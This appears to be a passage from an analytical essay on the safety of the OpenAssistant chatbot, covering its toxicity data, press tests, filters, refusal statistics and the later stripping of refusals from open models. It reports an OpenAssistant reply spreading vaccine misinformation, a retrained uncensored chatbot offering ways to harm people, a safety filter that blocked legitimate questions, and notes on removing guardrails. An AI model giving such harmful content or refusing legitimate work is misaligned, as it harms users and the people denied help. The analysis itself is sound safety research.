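Developers can use the scores to remove toxic messages or to collect them. Undi95 collected them from the project's second dataset to make *oasst2_toxic*. The file names suggest thresholds of 0.5 for both toxicity and spam and a restriction to English, but Undi95 doesn't say which toxicity score the threshold applies to.

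The messages were probably selected by their Detoxify score. They include "Why does my code suck?", a request for silly strategies for winning at Fortnite, and "That is definitely a rat, thank you." Reviewers are unlikely to have rated the last of these as rude, but words like "suck", "silly" and "rat" could easily raise a classifier's score. The larger files keep both the Detoxify score and the reviewers' score for every message, so anyone could confirm this by checking which one never falls below 0.5 in the selection.

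The selection also contains plenty of real abuse, including a rant about racist killings. But it includes a student's question about finding adoptive parents after an unplanned pregnancy, and a calm answer about overcoming sex addiction that recommends seeing a therapist. A developer who removed everything above the threshold would lose these too, although an assistant needs good examples of such sensitive conversations. Most of what the filter caught is swearing, insults and jokes about bodily functions, so it would also be of little use to someone hoping to train a model on forbidden knowledge. Undi95, who had wanted to see what counted as toxic, concluded that "it's trash."

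## How safe the trained models were

OpenAssistant made its models by fine-tuning existing language models on OASST1, sometimes together with other datasets. Kilcher and colleagues reported that the models' replies were highly consistent with LAION's guidelines, but they gave no safety benchmark. They tested general knowledge and reasoning, programming, and how other language models rated the replies. They also gave one model some political questionnaires and found it more balanced than ChatGPT, but called those results very preliminary. None of these tests measured how the models respond to harmful requests. Even a model that followed the guidelines perfectly might not be safe, because the guidelines preferred warnings to refusals.

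The same researchers warned that the models might behave unsafely and were probably vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model reads. They recommended using the models only for academic research.

The project's website nevertheless let the public chat with the models. When OpenAssistant (2023) announced them in April, it said the chat interface would "soon" use a separate safety system, so the models were available before that system was in place.

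### The New York Times tests

*Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023), an article in The New York Times, described a wave of chatbots that lacked many of Google's and OpenAI's controls. Around the time OpenAssistant was released in April, the newspaper asked it about the apparent dangers of the Covid-19 vaccine. The chatbot replied that the manufacturers didn't care if people died and that "they just want money".

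By July, the chatbot's replies were closer to the medical consensus. Thompson doesn't explain the change. OpenAssistant may have switched to a newer model, or the replies may have differed by chance, since chatbots normally generate text partly at random.

The vaccine reply broke LAION's rules about using verified information and including warnings on medical topics. It is a clear exception to the consistency that Kilcher and colleagues reported, but one reply isn't enough to tell how common such exceptions were.

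Thompson also reports several prompts that ChatGPT or Google's chatbot, Bard, would have handled more carefully:

- When the newspaper asked for a diagnosis of a lump on the neck, OpenAssistant gave medical advice and mentioned further biopsies.
- It criticised President Biden's term for a lack of significant policy changes.
- It wrote a sexually suggestive story about a woman seducing someone, which ChatGPT refused to do.

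These examples are fairly mild. Mentioning a biopsy could encourage someone to see a doctor, and LAION's rules for replies did not ban suggestive stories. The reply about Biden may have broken a rule, because LAION wanted at least two viewpoints when a user asked for the assistant's opinion. But Thompson quotes only one sentence of the reply, and the rest may have been more balanced.

The newspaper got worse replies from WizardLM-Uncensored, a chatbot that the developer Eric Hartford had retrained to counteract its moderation. It declined some prompts, such as one asking how to build a bomb, but offered several methods of harming people and detailed instructions for using drugs. Thompson describes nothing comparable from OpenAssistant. The article doesn't give the number of prompts or say whether both chatbots received the same ones. The article is good evidence that OpenAssistant was less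 guarded than ChatGPT, but weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAssistant was.

### The dispute over limits

According to Thompson, some of OpenAssistant's leaders pushed for moderation, while some volunteers questioned whether the model should have any limits. One person on the project's Discord server argued that the model should repeat a racist slur 1,000 times if asked. They called the example ridiculous and offensive, but meant the principle seriously. That position went well beyond the informed-consent approach, which still allowed refusals in the worst cases.

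Kilcher told Thompson that some people would certainly misuse the model but that the benefits outweighed the harms. He thought the real problem with fake news was distribution, because 10,000 fake articles sitting on a hard drive hurt nobody, but one on the front page of a newspaper does. On that view, social networks and publishers should do most of the policing.

This argument is reasonable for propaganda, which needs an audience, although a model that makes fake articles easier to produce also gives the platforms more of them to catch. It doesn't work for harms that need no audience, such as someone following bad medical advice or using a model's instructions to poison a relative. The vaccine reply could have misled the person who asked for it even if nobody else read it.

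### A separate safety system

The project also tried to put limits outside the model by developing a separate safety system called blade2blade. Andreas Köpf, a co-founder who led the team, told Thompson that the system was too cautious in early tests and blocked replies to some legitimate questions. The team was still refining it in July 2023.

The developer SummerSigh published a small language model that generates "rules of thumb", which are short statements of social norms such as "it's wrong to steal", and planned to use it in OpenAssistant. Other volunteers trained classifiers to label risky messages. A system with both parts could detect a risky message and then give the chatbot a norm to follow in its reply. It is not clear whether blade2blade used these particular models, or how it combined its parts.

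More is known about the data that volunteers had for such models. Nguyen, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *The OIG Dataset*, announced OIG-moderation, a safety dataset from the company Ontocord.ai, alongside a much larger collection of training instructions. It drew on:

- Anthropic's conversations in which people tried to provoke a model
- public data about socially acceptable behaviour
- online comments from Civil Comments, rewritten as instructions
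- prompts from the LAION community, some of them possibly sexual
- artificial messages about depression, which a grammar-correcting model had built from lists of words

OIG-moderation therefore contained the kind of harmful request that LAION had told OASST1's volunteers not to write. LAION's *Open Instruction Generalist* lists a first version of 66K and a second of 134K. If those figures count examples, the second version was nearly as large as OASST1. The project had plenty of material about harmful requests, but intended it for a filter and not for the assistant's own conversations.

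A model trained on OIG-moderation would label a message with categories such as "hate", "sexual content" or "needs intervention", and the chatbot's operator would decide which labels to block. For example, an operator could allow sexual content but block attempts to extract personal information. Nguyen and colleagues hoped to eventually let the rules vary by place and by user, because standards differ by country and age. They also admitted that no open safety system existed on the scale of ChatGPT's.

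Volunteers were still adding data in March 2023, when Shahul ES contributed examples for training safety models and gave each label a confidence score (*Reddit confessions dataset*, 2023). Developers could then set their own threshold and leave out labels that scored below it.

Some over-caution is hard to avoid in a filter that checks every message. If it wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate messages and the errors are independent, a conversation with five legitimate messages has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one false block. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce these errors but let more harmful requests through.

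The refined version may never have appeared. In an undated copy of the code repository, OpenAssistant's safety folder was last changed about three months before the folder with the code for running the chatbot. Developers may have continued the work elsewhere, but Kilcher announced the end of the project in October 2023, and no public evaluation of a finished system seems to exist.

### Why people may have preferred fewer refusals

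In April 2023, the volunteer project OpenAssistant published a study in which people compared its model's replies with those of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAssistant's model was a version of Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters. People preferred its replies in 48.3% of comparisons and GPT-3.5-turbo's in 51.7%.

heise online attributes part of this result to ChatGPT's greater censorship. The question about spirit rituals shows how this could happen. Most people would presumably choose OpenAssistant's explanation over ChatGPT's refusal, and in this case they would be right. But they might also choose an answer over a refusal when the refusal was justified, and the study would count that as a win too.

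A few such prompts can make a large difference. According to heise, OpenAssistant's score falls to about 40% without some prompts on which it did unusually well. Suppose it won 40% of comparisons on ordinary prompts, and all of them on prompts that ChatGPT refused. If ChatGPT refused 14% of the prompts, OpenAssistant's overall score would be:

0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.40 ≈ 0.48

This almost exactly matches the published result. The match doesn't prove that refusals caused that result, because heise doesn't report how many of the unusual prompts ChatGPT had refused.

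The AI researcher Jeremy Howard was among those who criticised the claim that OpenAssistant could compete with GPT-3.5. In the later version of their paper, Kilcher and colleagues replaced the study with automatic benchmarks. In one, language models judged the chatbots' replies and gave each chatbot an Elo rating, as used in chess. ChatGPT scored 1110 and a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model scored 997. Under the usual Elo formula, OpenAssistant would win about 34% of comparisons. Language models may judge differently from people, but the result fits heise's view that 48.3% was too flattering.

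### What TrustGPT measured

In *TRUSTGPT*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared eight models on toxicity, bias and moral judgement. For the toxicity test, they asked each model to say something toxic in response to short descriptions of behaviour, such as "being compassionate", that people had already judged to be good, bad or acceptable. They repeated the test with "bad" and "harmful" in place of "toxic". Each model received 500 prompts for each of the three wordings.

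They then removed refusals and scored the remaining replies with Perspective API, a classifier that defines toxicity almost the same way as Detoxify and also scores it from 0 to 1. In a separate test, they asked the models to say something toxic as a member of a group, such as women or Muslims, and counted refusals for eight groups.

| Model | Average toxicity, good behaviour ("toxic" wording) | Average refusal rate, eight groups |
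|---|---|---|
| FastChat | 0.384 | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 0.254 | 57% |
| Vicuna | 0.225 | 79% |
| OpenAssistant (12B) | 0.071 | 35% |
| ChatGLM | 0.061 | 46% |
| Koala | 0.060 | 61% |
| LLaMA | 0.049 | 13% |
| Alpaca | 0.039 | 6% |

OpenAssistant had a lower toxicity score than ChatGPT for every combination of wording and type of behaviour, but this doesn't show that it was safer, because ChatGPT refused more often and Huang and colleagues left those refusals out of the average.

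But the missing refusals probably don't explain the whole gap. If each refusal counted as zero, and the models refused as often in the toxicity test as in the group test, ChatGPT's average would be 0.254 × 0.43 ≈ 0.11, still more than twice OpenAssistant's 0.071 × 0.65 ≈ 0.05.

Much of the rest is probably due to ability. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model may not understand the request and may produce something irrelevant. LLaMA and Alpaca rarely refused but had the lowest scores in the table, so their scores can't be due to caution. The examples also suggest that ChatGPT was better at writing nasty text. Its tirade against somebody taking a parking space scored 0.830. It called them a "selfish jerk" and blamed them for the state of the world. For somebody leaving dog mess at a door, OpenAssistant wrote only "Go away!", which scored 0.285.

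The refusal rates are also approximate. Huang and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained the words "language model" or began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". LAION had told volunteers to mention that the assistant was a language model when they gave risky advice, so a model that had learned to do this could answer a request and still be counted as refusing. A refusal in unusual words would be counted as an answer, so it would stay in the toxicity test and probably lower the average toxicity.

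OpenAssistant refused requests for toxic remarks more consistently across groups than ChatGPT did. Its refusal rates ranged from 24% for men to 46% for Jews, while ChatGPT's ranged from 22% for men to 81% for Muslims. OpenAssistant's rates for white and Black people were nearly equal, at about 36%. Huang and colleagues treat large differences as possible bias, because such a request is equally bad whichever group it targets. OpenAssistant did better by that standard, but mainly because it refused less often for religious groups.

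ChatGPT did best on moral judgement, classifying more than 90% of behaviours acceptably when Huang and colleagues allowed some leeway for borderline cases. The other models scored much lower.

These tests measured how rude a model would be on request, and rudeness is a minor harm compared with, for example, instructions for a poisoning. None of the tests included a request for help with anything dangerous, so we can't judge from them whether OpenAssistant's warnings were an adequate substitute for refusals.

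### Data, base models and filters

These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of OASST1 on OpenAssistant's replies, because ChatGPT and OpenAssistant had different base models and training data, and OpenAI had added its own controls.

Some of OpenAssistant's models started from Pythia, others from Meta's LLaMA or from Falcon, another open model. Huang and colleagues tested a version with 12 billion parameters. Thompson doesn't name the version that the newspaper used, so it may have been a different one.

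The models' training data also varied. For one Falcon model, the developers combined OASST1 with several other datasets, including nearly 17,000 examples from Vicuna's training data. Vicuna's developers had used conversations that people shared from ChatGPT, so this model could have learned ChatGPT's style of refusing even though OpenAssistant had banned ChatGPT's text from OASST1. heise online also found Anthropic's comparisons listed among the data for RLHF. A model trained on them might refuse a harmful request because of the work of Anthropic's workers rather than that of OpenAssistant's volunteers.

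To isolate the effect of OASST1, researchers would need to give the same harmful prompts to a base model before and after fine-tuning it on that dataset alone. Repeating the test with other base models would show how much the choice of model matters, and adding the blade2blade filter would show what it contributes. Kilcher and colleagues compared the general ability of models before and after fine-tuning, but not their safety.

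Bianchi and colleagues' test of Guanaco comes closest to evidence of the data's effect. But it involved only one base model, so it can't show how much of Guanaco's tendency to warn users and then help them came from OASST1.

The New York Times examples probably have different causes. A filter could have stopped the seduction story, since it would only have to recognise a sexual request. The vaccine reply is harder to blame on a missing filter, because a question about vaccine safety is legitimate and blocking it would be the kind of over-caution Köpf described. A better base model or better training examples would have helped more with that reply.

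### Open models without refusals in 2026

By 2026, people were removing refusals from much more capable models. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are not far behind proprietary ones. It says that removing guardrails from open-weight models used to take time and expertise, but has recently become much easier and more popular. The version on WNYC's website adds that developers can't monitor what people ask these models. The evidence of misuse is still anecdotal. For example, somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. Better refusals in the training data can make an open model safer as released, but people can still remove those refusals afterwards.
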